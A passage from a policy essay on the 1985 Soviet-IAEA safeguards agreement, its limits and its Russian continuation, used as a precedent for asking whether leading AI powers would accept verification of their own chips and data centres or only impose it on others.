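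On 22 September the Soviet delegate, Morozov, told the IAEA's General Conference that his government was ready to begin negotiations. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-First Plenary Meeting* (1983) shows that he too presented the offer as a response to the wishes of non-nuclear states. The Dutch delegate welcomed the offer the same morning, confirmed that the Soviet Union had made it at the special session, and said that the safeguards system needed universal support. The system had lost some credibility in June 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor that the agency was inspecting.

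That afternoon Bulgaria praised the Soviet decision as a contribution to peace. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1983), the Bulgarian delegate also described the four Soviet-designed reactors at Kozloduy, which supplied 26 per cent of his country's electricity. The Soviet Union was offering to choose a few of its reactors for safeguards, but Bulgaria had to keep all of its own under them.

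The timing has several plausible explanations. Moscow was campaigning against the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe, and most of the memorandum concerns that and other disarmament questions. The offer takes up two sentences and looks like one of many gestures that required little of Moscow. But Morozov also expressed concern about some fifty states that had not joined the NPT, naming Israel and South Africa. If Moscow wanted such states to accept inspection, they could easily reply that it refused inspection itself, which was no longer true of the other nuclear parties to the treaty.

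Brezhnev's government made the offer, and the Soviet Union and the IAEA signed the agreement on 21 February 1985, when Konstantin Chernenko was leader. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader most closely associated with openness to inspection, took office eighteen days later, and the agreement came into force on 10 June.

### What the agreement allowed

The preamble to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985) describes the Soviet offer as an act of goodwill, meant to promote wider membership of the NPT, develop safeguards and encourage more states to accept them. The agreement's purpose would therefore "differ necessarily" from that of agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. This wording allowed Moscow to admit inspectors without giving up its principle of control, because they were not there to check on disarmament.

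Under Article 1, the Soviet Union gave the agency a list of peaceful facilities on its territory and could add or remove facilities as it saw fit. Under Article 2, the agency chose which listed facilities to inspect. Safeguards covered only the nuclear material in the facilities it chose, although the others on the list were open to inspection in principle.

When the agency selected a plant, the Soviet Union had to send a report, in Russian, on all the nuclear material there within thirty days of the end of that month. It also had to supply design information, including the plant's location, which had once been a closely guarded secret. The agency could examine the records, take its own measurements and ask for special inspections if the Soviet explanations were inadequate. Article 3 required the agency to use the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states, so an inspector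 at a Soviet power station would do much the same work as one in Hungary.

Most of the agreement's protections for Soviet secrets were not unusual. Moscow could object to individual inspectors, and the Board would intervene only if repeated refusals got in the way of inspection. Moscow could also have particularly sensitive design information examined on Soviet premises instead of sending it to Vienna. The agency needed Soviet consent to publish even summary figures on the safeguarded material.

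The largest difference from a comprehensive agreement was that the Soviet Union could withdraw material from an inspected plant, or take the whole plant off the list, by notifying the agency. It normally had to give notice in advance and specify the date and the amount and composition of the material, but it did not have to give a reason or promise peaceful use. In "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define, it could give notice afterwards.

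A VVER-440 reactor makes about 103 kilograms of plutonium a year. Moscow could have given notice, removed a year's used fuel from an inspected VVER-440 and made bombs from the plutonium without breaking the agreement. But if someone had removed fuel containing 6 kilograms without notice, Moscow would have been in breach, even if the fuel had gone to a civilian laboratory. Article 28 accordingly defines the inspectors' task as detecting unauthorised "withdrawal". The word "diversion" appears only in the preamble, in a description of what non-nuclear-weapon states must accept.

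If the agency could not verify that material had stayed in place, the Board could ask Moscow to correct the problem and then report the failure to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, and it could avoid the procedure by withdrawing the plant. Either side could also end the agreement on six months' notice if, after consultation, it thought the agreement no longer served its purpose.

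Article 22 dealt with other agreements that might require safeguards inside the Soviet Union, such as a contract with a foreign uranium supplier. The agency could suspend safeguards under the other agreement as long as the 1985 agreement covered at least as much material of equivalent composition. Inspectors would then not have had to follow the supplier's own uranium from plant to plant. Moscow had apparently arranged its heavy-water sale to India to avoid a demand for reciprocal inspection. Article 22 gave it a way to meet such a demand without opening more plants.

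Money was another limit. The preamble states that the agency should spend no more than it needed to achieve the agreement's purpose. The agency paid for its own inspections, so every member state contributed to the cost of inspecting Soviet reactors. In 1962, Emelyanov had objected to inspecting American reactors for the same reason. The agency's draft budget for 1983 was $92.8 million, a third of which, about $31 million, was for safeguards worldwide. The Saudi delegate to the 1982 conference already worried that this share was too large.

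### Inspectors at Soviet plants

IAEA inspectors had visited a Soviet power station as trainees before the agreement. The IAEA Bulletin's *Close-up on safeguards training* (1985), which Soviet officials and IAEA staff wrote together, records that from 1979 the Soviet Union paid for five courses that trained 74 people from 24 countries. The latest, in June 1984, began with a day at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the country's leading nuclear research centre. The group then spent a week at the Novovoronezh power station and two days at a radiochemical institute.

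The trainees rehearsed a complete inspection at Novovoronezh. They spent a day checking simulated records for inconsistencies, then measured real fuel from a VVER-440. To estimate how much uranium was in a fresh fuel element, they used a neutron detector that fits around it like a collar. They used a different detector on used fuel at the storage pond. Finally, they compared their measurements with the accounts.

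Like the inspections in Eastern Europe, these courses suggest that Moscow was not mainly protecting the secrets of its ordinary power stations. But a training course was easier to accept than an inspection, because the hosts decided when it took place and a trainee who found a discrepancy in simulated records had nothing to report to the Board. Until 1982, Moscow still refused to let an outside body judge its accounts.

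Vladimir Petrovsky, a Soviet diplomat, told the UN General Assembly on 8 November 1985 that the first real inspections had taken place in August, according to the United Nations' *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1985). A delegate to the IAEA General Conference that autumn gave the same month. Inspectors could not usefully have come much earlier. If the agency selected a plant in June, when the agreement came into force, the first Soviet report on its material was due by 30 July, and until then the inspectors would have had no declared figures to check.

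Petrovsky said that good cooperation had greatly shortened the usual preparations. The dates support this. The Soviet Union took three years to get from its offer to a working agreement and the United States took thirteen, although Moscow had three earlier agreements to copy. Petrovsky also claimed "maximum flexibility" in accepting inspectors and settling how much inspection they needed to do, but he gave no figures, so that is harder to check.

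Moscow may have hurried for diplomatic reasons. The third conference to review the NPT opened in Geneva on 27 August 1985, and the previous one, in 1980, had failed to agree on a final declaration. The Soviet delegation could now say that inspectors had visited its country too. This time the conference agreed on a declaration, but it had many other subjects to discuss, and Petrovsky's account contains no evidence that the Soviet inspections decided the outcome.

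Petrovsky did not name the plants or say how many inspections there had been. The published agreement does not name them either, because the Soviet Union supplied the list separately. The preamble refers only to "several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors", which leaves out the uranium enrichment and plutonium separation plants that mattered most for weapons.

Even a generous selection of power stations would have covered a small part of the Soviet industry. According to Morozov, the country had about 16,000 megawatts of nuclear generating capacity at the beginning of 1982. One VVER-440 would have accounted for:

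440 ÷ 16,000 = 0.0275, or less than 3 per cent

The agency would have needed to inspect about eighteen such reactors to cover half the capacity, and it would have been confirming the location of material that Moscow was free to take away. The model agreement limits inspections to 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor, so this would have taken up to 900 inspector-days a year.

### A token or a first breach

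The agreement was arguably a token, since it did not verify any Soviet promise about weapons, and Soviet diplomats did not really claim otherwise. Moscow still thought that the important inspections were in other countries. In his speech reporting the first inspections, Petrovsky called for safeguards in non-nuclear countries on all nuclear material that could be used for explosives. He also wanted the agency to concentrate its limited resources on "near nuclear" countries, especially those outside the NPT, and named South Africa, Israel and Pakistan as causes of concern.

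This priority is also the best defence of such a small agreement. An inspector sent to Novovoronezh could not inspect a country that might be building its first bomb. If the aim was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, a few inspections in the Soviet Union could remove a political objection, but hundreds would have wasted money. Moscow also supported safeguards in more practical ways. In 1982 it promised 2 million roubles for technical work on safeguards over the next three years, plus 450,000 for training. By 1985 it planned to spend 5 million on its support programme from 1986 to 1988.

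The other interpretation is that the agreement was Moscow's first step away from its refusal, dating from the 1940s, to accept inspectors at home. Petrovsky gave some support to this view by suggesting that the agency's experience could help verify nuclear disarmament, beginning with an end to the production of material for weapons. Inspectors checking such a ban would have had to enter Soviet enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the 1985 agreement left out. However, governments have never concluded a treaty banning this production.

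Soviet policy changed a great deal over the next six years. In September 1986 Moscow agreed at a European security conference in Stockholm to let other states inspect military activities on its territory without a right of refusal. The next month, when a Soviet nuclear submarine had an accident in the Atlantic, Moscow immediately notified the IAEA. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told the United Nations that Moscow had acted in the spirit of a new convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, and from 1988 American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk.

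The IAEA agreement probably caused none of this. Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting arms agreements, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had shown the harm that secrecy about nuclear accidents could do. The missile inspections were also reciprocal, unlike the IAEA's. Soviet inspectors went to American bases and lived near a missile plant in Utah. For the Soviet military, this was a much better exchange than admitting an international agency and getting no access to American weapons in return.

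Moscow had made some concessions on inspection before the 1985 agreement. In 1976 it signed a treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The treaty allowed American observers at the largest explosions but did not come into force until 1990. The 1982 memorandum accepted on-site inspection "on an agreed basis" for a ban on chemical weapons. Both the chemical ban and the missile treaty fit the old Soviet principle, because the inspectors would be checking disarmament.

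The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991 departed most clearly from that principle. It let American inspectors count the warheads on missiles that the Soviet Union was allowed to keep, which Zorin had refused McCloy thirty years earlier. The IAEA agreement was a smaller departure, because it admitted inspectors to a state that had not renounced nuclear weapons. The Soviet refusal was therefore already weakening under Brezhnev and Chernenko, at least for inspections of civilian plants that Moscow could end whenever it liked.

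### The agreement in Russia

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its place in the NPT and its agreement with the IAEA. The other successor states joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. Soviet-built power stations in Ukraine and Lithuania therefore came under comprehensive safeguards, while stations in Russia with the same designs and technical secrets could still be inspected only if Moscow listed them and the agency selected them.

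In 1996 Russia, the United States and the IAEA began work on a more ambitious arrangement, the Trilateral Initiative. The agency would have checked that material removed from Russian and American weapons programmes did not return to them. Unlike the 1985 agreement, this would have verified a promise by the nuclear powers. Specialists spent six years on methods for measuring the material without revealing warhead designs, but the three sides ended the work in 2002 and never put the arrangement into practice.

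Russia has used its voluntary list to reassure foreign customers. In the late 2000s it opened an international uranium enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia for countries that would buy fuel instead of building their own enrichment plants. It put the centre on the list, and in 2010 the agency began applying safeguards to a reserve of reactor fuel there. This fits the purpose stated in the preamble to the 1985 agreement fairly well, because the inspections were meant to make a non-proliferation scheme more acceptable to other governments.

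Russia also signed an additional protocol in March 2000, which came into force in October 2007. The agency drew up the model for these protocols after finding that Iraq, an NPT member, had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors. Non-nuclear-weapon states that accept a protocol must give the agency more information and wider access, so that inspectors can look for undeclared activities as well as count declared material. Nuclear-weapon states, such as Russia, choose which of these measures to accept. The web page for the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* lists the Russian protocol, dated 8 January 2008, as an addition to the Soviet agreement.

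Searching Russia for a secret weapons programme would make little sense, since it may lawfully have one. Information about its nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states is more useful, because the agency can compare it with what those countries declare. If Russia reported exporting equipment that the buyer had not mentioned, inspectors would know what to ask about. This partly answers Trivedi's 1967 objection that nobody checked what the nuclear powers passed on to others. But a government that wanted to help another country build a bomb in secret could leave the export out of its report.

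## Whether leading AI powers would favour verification that binds only others

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of artificial intelligence (AI) governance, describes IAEA safeguards as the most frequently cited model for international control of AI. It also criticises the inequality that Trivedi complained about in 1967, in which five powers keep nuclear weapons but forbid them to others. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers in a similar way would inspect most of the world but not the United States or China, where companies build the most capable systems.

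One-sided verification requires some parties to an arrangement to accept inspection and exempts the powers that promote it. Some writers expect something close to this, because the leading states control the chips that everyone else needs. Others think it would miss the main danger, because the most powerful systems would be in the exempt states.

### Inspection as a condition of supply

Training an AI model means running an enormous calculation on specialised chips in a data centre. Few companies can produce the most advanced chips, and US law restricts where they may sell them. The US government can therefore make inspection a condition of sale, as nuclear suppliers did with item-specific safeguards.

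Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe such a system, most of which resembles IAEA safeguards. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would keep watch between visits. When a chip wore out, someone would confirm its disposal to prevent secret resale.

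The scheme works through export controls, so the inspectors would mainly visit other countries. In one of the paper's examples, a company in Singapore buys chips under licence and sends them on to China. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare their plan with the NPT, which they say "united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands". This describes the treaty poorly, because its text does not mention terrorists and the Soviet list of possible nuclear powers included West Germany, Japan and Canada. An AI regime that closely followed the NPT would send inspectors into respectable industrial states as well as deny chips to terrorist groups and small pariah states.

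*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, or IAIA. Including every state that develops advanced AI could reduce some risks, but the paper considers "an IAIA composed of US allies, without China" more likely. Export controls would encourage countries to join, since members could expect easier access to chips. Such an agency would exclude America's main rival but could still inspect American data centres, so it would be one-sided only if Washington also exempted itself.

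The stronger prediction, that leading states will demand checks abroad and refuse them at home, is an inference from these proposals. A government that can get inspectors into a foreign data centre by threatening to withhold chips does not have to offer access to its own in return.

Other writers draw on the NPT's bargain, in which states give up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Klein and Patrick examined in 2024 whether AI could use similar conditional access. The AI equivalent would presumably offer chips or models to states that accepted inspection. Exporting governments would have to enforce it together, because the IAEA does not run nuclear export controls either.

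*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the two strongest precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged class of members, and its inspectors visit declared plants in the United States and China on the same legal basis as anywhere else. A government that wanted an exemption would therefore have good reason to prefer the NPT as a model.

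### Mutual checks between rivals

The opposing view is that rival powers would need to verify each other's restraint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since "one-sided restraint could put states at a strategic disadvantage". Inspecting Malaysia or Brazil would not reassure the United States about Chinese laboratories or China about American ones.

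Under the Soviet principle of as much control as disarmament, neither the United States nor China would have to admit inspectors now, because neither has renounced advanced AI. But if they agreed to stop training models above a certain size, inspection would have to cover both to check that they kept the agreement, as it would have under the Soviet plan of 1947.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, look at how countries could check claims "about each other's AI development". They concede that many of the ideal methods do not yet exist, but think physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for the missing technology. West Germany argued the reverse in 1967, hoping that instruments would make up for less access.

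A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The draft borrows a clause from the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, in which each side used its own satellites and other remote surveillance and promised not to interfere with the other's. It also draws on an American-Soviet precedent for inspections that one side can demand when it suspects a violation. Both leading powers would be subject to verification, but smaller countries might object that only those two would run their own verification efforts.

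Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect rivals to check each other, though for a harsher reason. They think a state close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals into hacking the project or even bombing its data centres. This threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspection. A state that let inspectors confirm that a data centre was running ordinary services could hope to protect it from attack. The paper therefore supports both controlling the supply of chips to weak actors and having strong ones inspect each other.

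It also suggests a way to address the fear of espionage that kept inspectors out of the Soviet Union. An AI system could examine the code inside a data centre and report only whether the operator was complying, whereas a human inspector would remember whatever else he saw. However, each government would have to trust software that its rival could have altered, so both would probably need to inspect the AI system itself.

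The two positions rest partly on different views of the danger. If the main worry is that a terrorist group will use AI to design a pathogen, it makes sense to monitor exported chips. If the worry is that a leading developer will lose control of its newest system, or that its government will use the system to dominate others, inspectors have to go where the newest systems are. Inspecting West Germany addressed the nuclear danger that most concerned Moscow, but inspecting German data centres would not address the danger of an uncontrollable American AI system.

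*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the differences between them. For example, private companies play a much larger part in AI. A government could therefore have its own officials inspect domestic developers while refusing foreign inspectors. That might make AI safer without giving other governments a reason to believe it is safer.

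### American checks on exported chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That was enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026.

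American officials already visit foreign buyers to check that controlled goods are where they should be. These end-use checks usually need the host government's cooperation. In October 2022 the Commerce Department warned that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would begin restricting exports to the company concerned. The checks are more one-sided than IAEA safeguards have ever been, in that the officials work for the supplying state and the inspected state has no seat on a board that supervises them.

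In November 2026, a new rule extended American export controls to address Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries instead of importing chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. More than twenty countries, including China, are under such an embargo, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

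Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip introduced in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit comes to:

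1,980 × 8 = about 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

A Chinese company could therefore rent up to about 760 H100s in a data centre, or in a group of linked data centres, without triggering this part of the rule. That limit is low compared with the number of chips that smugglers are thought to have brought into China in two years, which is almost 600 times as large.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the American government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. It calls this "diversion", the same word the IAEA uses. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States do not need these licences if the required reports are made. Data centres and exporters have to investigate who owns their customers. If a government tolerates evasion, Washington may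 restrict imports from that country or tighten controls on chips sold there.

Congress has also been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some way to show whether anyone has moved them illegally. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would allow "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location as one method, but the Commerce Department could choose another. In mid-November legislators were still negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

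The bill would also permit companies simply to attest where their chips are, or make the chips answer electronic signals. Signals can establish a location because nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a computer in Singapore sends a question to a chip and gets the answer 4 milliseconds later. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip can be no further away than:

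2 × 300 = 600 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a signal from Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. But he might copy the secret key that identifies the chip and leave a decoy in Singapore.

The Semiconductor Industry Association told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said the company's experts had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this account, which appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

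Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that if audits are periodic and not random, a company can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this problem, since they too must usually give notice. But for the comparison with safeguards, the bill's most important limit is geographical. The requirement applies to chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not open any American data centre to inspection.

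### Chinese objections and proposals

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. The Chinese objection resembles the old Soviet one, because a chip that reports its location from inside a Chinese data centre would be giving information to a foreign power. China also had a commercial reason to object, since distrust of American chips helps Chinese manufacturers.

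China's proposals emphasise equality. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and unilateral restrictions on supply. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. Under these principles China would have the same obligations as everyone else. But neither proposal provided for inspectors with a right to enter data centres, so China committed itself to very little by promising equal treatment.

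Beijing and Washington have also begun to deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American rule on data centres came into force the same day.

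US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

This promise would be especially hard to verify because an inspector would have to examine the command systems of weapons that both countries intend to keep. Zorin refused McCloy this kind of inspection in 1961. The understanding does bind both leading powers equally, though it includes no inspection. The American export rules, by contrast, impose unequal checks without a treaty.

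### The Manchester Compact

Britain has made the proposal that comes closest to inspecting the leading developers. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

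Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the AI laboratories. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the exchange. The experts would check companies, most of the leading ones American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Burnham did not say who would employ the experts or whether a government could refuse them entry. He offered the services of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but this offer does not yet amount to an international inspectorate.

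Byrne, a member of Parliament, asked whether the companies would cooperate. He said the American developer Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe. If a developer can redact such evidence, other governments may learn little from an inspection even when the inspector has seen a lot. The Soviet Union protected itself similarly in 1985, when it required the IAEA to get its consent before publishing even summary figures on inspected material.

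Britain's proposed compact would also cover Britain if it applied to all developers. But the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. The checks that Britain wants everywhere will remain voluntary in Britain until there is such an agreement or law.

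The plan will also have to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. Burnham's wish to concentrate powerful models in the hands of "good actors" may be another difficulty. This could mean keeping the models from criminals, which most governments would support, or letting a few governments decide which others deserve them.

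The current measures and proposals differ in whom they would inspect:

| Measure | Who faces checks | Who does the checking | Is the proposer included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American end-use checks and export rule | Foreign buyers and data centres | American officials, exporters and data centre operators | No |
| Chip Security Act | Foreign holders of American chips | Depends on the method chosen | No |
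| Chinese proposals of 2023 and 2025 | No inspection specified | Nobody | Yes, in principle |
| US-China understanding on military AI | No inspection announced | Nobody | Yes, both powers |
| Manchester Compact | AI developers | Independent experts, not yet named | Yes, if it covers all developers |

### How far the Soviet comparison holds

American policy on chips looks somewhat like one-sided verification, but the conditions that made the Soviet policy workable are only partly present. The NPT defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had already set off a nuclear explosion, and governments accepted that distinction by joining the treaty. No comparable event separates the AI powers from other countries. A threshold based on computing power would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip.

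The United States has instead issued a new rule of its own, which sorts companies by where they are headquartered and countries by smuggling risk. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. This is quicker than negotiating a treaty, but other countries have made no commitments and gained no rights. The United States wants them to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The NPT, by contrast, includes a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

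The United States and China also lack a third state that both want to restrain, as Washington and Moscow had in West Germany. Washington's main concern is China. It lists Malaysia and Singapore because their companies might supply Chinese ones, not because it expects either country to build superintelligence. China has no reason to help enforce controls directed at itself, whereas Moscow had strong reasons to help Washington inspect West Germany. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the United States and China would cooperate against terrorists and pariah states. That is possible, since Washington and Moscow worked together over South Africa in 1977, but terrorists and pariah states would be unlikely to sign a treaty and admit inspectors.

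American control over chips resembles Soviet control over reactor fuel, except that a reactor needs new fuel regularly, while a chip keeps working for years after delivery. The chip supplier's influence therefore depends mainly on the buyer wanting the next generation. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose chips that would stop working unless the supplier periodically renewed their authorisation. This would make chips more like fuel, but it would also justify the Chinese regulator's fear of remote shutdown. China is building up its own chip industry, and countries that resent American conditions may eventually be able to buy there.

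Inspectors can at least count chips. If a data centre's records list 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,000, someone has to explain the missing 1,000. But if all 10,000 are present, the inspector still does not know what they have been calculating or for whom. The November rule exists because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without moving them. To detect this, an inspector would have to examine customer records and perhaps the calculations themselves, which companies guard closely.

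A trained model is even harder to account for. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy without removing anything, whereas stealing 6 kilograms of plutonium leaves the store 6 kilograms short. IAEA-style safeguards might therefore verify who has the means to train a powerful model, but not who already has one.

### The countries facing inspection

American allies objected to an earlier and broader scheme. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The European Commission complained that it restricted some EU members but not others. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners and allies, as Morrison Foerster recounts. The November rule formally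 repealed the Diffusion Rule.

The new list is much shorter, so fewer governments have reason to complain. Singapore responded by reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). That is a cautious response, given that its companies could lose business. The exemption for American companies could give it a grievance, since an American-owned data centre in Singapore could receive chips without a licence while a Singaporean competitor would need one. Similarly, West German reactor exporters complained in 1967 that inspection would burden them but not their rivals in the nuclear powers.

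The United States answered West German objections by offering to open its own civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA. It has less reason to make a similar offer now. The NPT needed West Germany's signature, which gave West Germany leverage, but an American export rule takes effect without Singapore's consent. The affected countries can object, buy fewer American chips or enforce the rule half-heartedly. They would have much more influence over a treaty, because the United States would need their agreement. The leading powers may therefore find it easier to impose one-sided verification through export rules than to negotiate it in a treaty.

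### Conduct that would settle the question

The clearest evidence would be an American decision about American data centres. If Congress required the same location checks for chips at home and abroad, the inequality would be smaller, although American officials might still do all the checking. If Washington let Chinese or international inspectors count the chips in a large American data centre, that would be strong evidence against the prediction of one-sided verification. The prediction would be largely right if Washington refused such inspections while asking other states to accept an international inspectorate.

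The agenda of talks between Washington and Beijing would also indicate their priorities. If they followed the NPT model, they would discuss which other countries should have advanced chips and how to monitor them. If each mainly feared the other, they would discuss limits on their own training runs and what evidence the other side would accept. The published commitments on "guardrails" and human involvement are too vague to show which of these they are discussing.

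China could test its principle of equality by offering access to a data centre that uses Chinese chips, since American suppliers could not demand that access as a condition of purchase. Britain could do something similar by making checks on developers compulsory at home before the G20 agrees to anything.

The Soviet safeguards agreement of 1985 let Moscow choose which plants to list and withdraw them without giving a reason. An AI power's offer of access would need to be checked for similar terms. A government that admitted inspectors to a few old data centres on those terms would be making a political gesture. The government would have accepted verification only if inspectors could also visit the sites where its companies were training their newest models, and if it could not remove those sites from the list when a visit became inconvenient.
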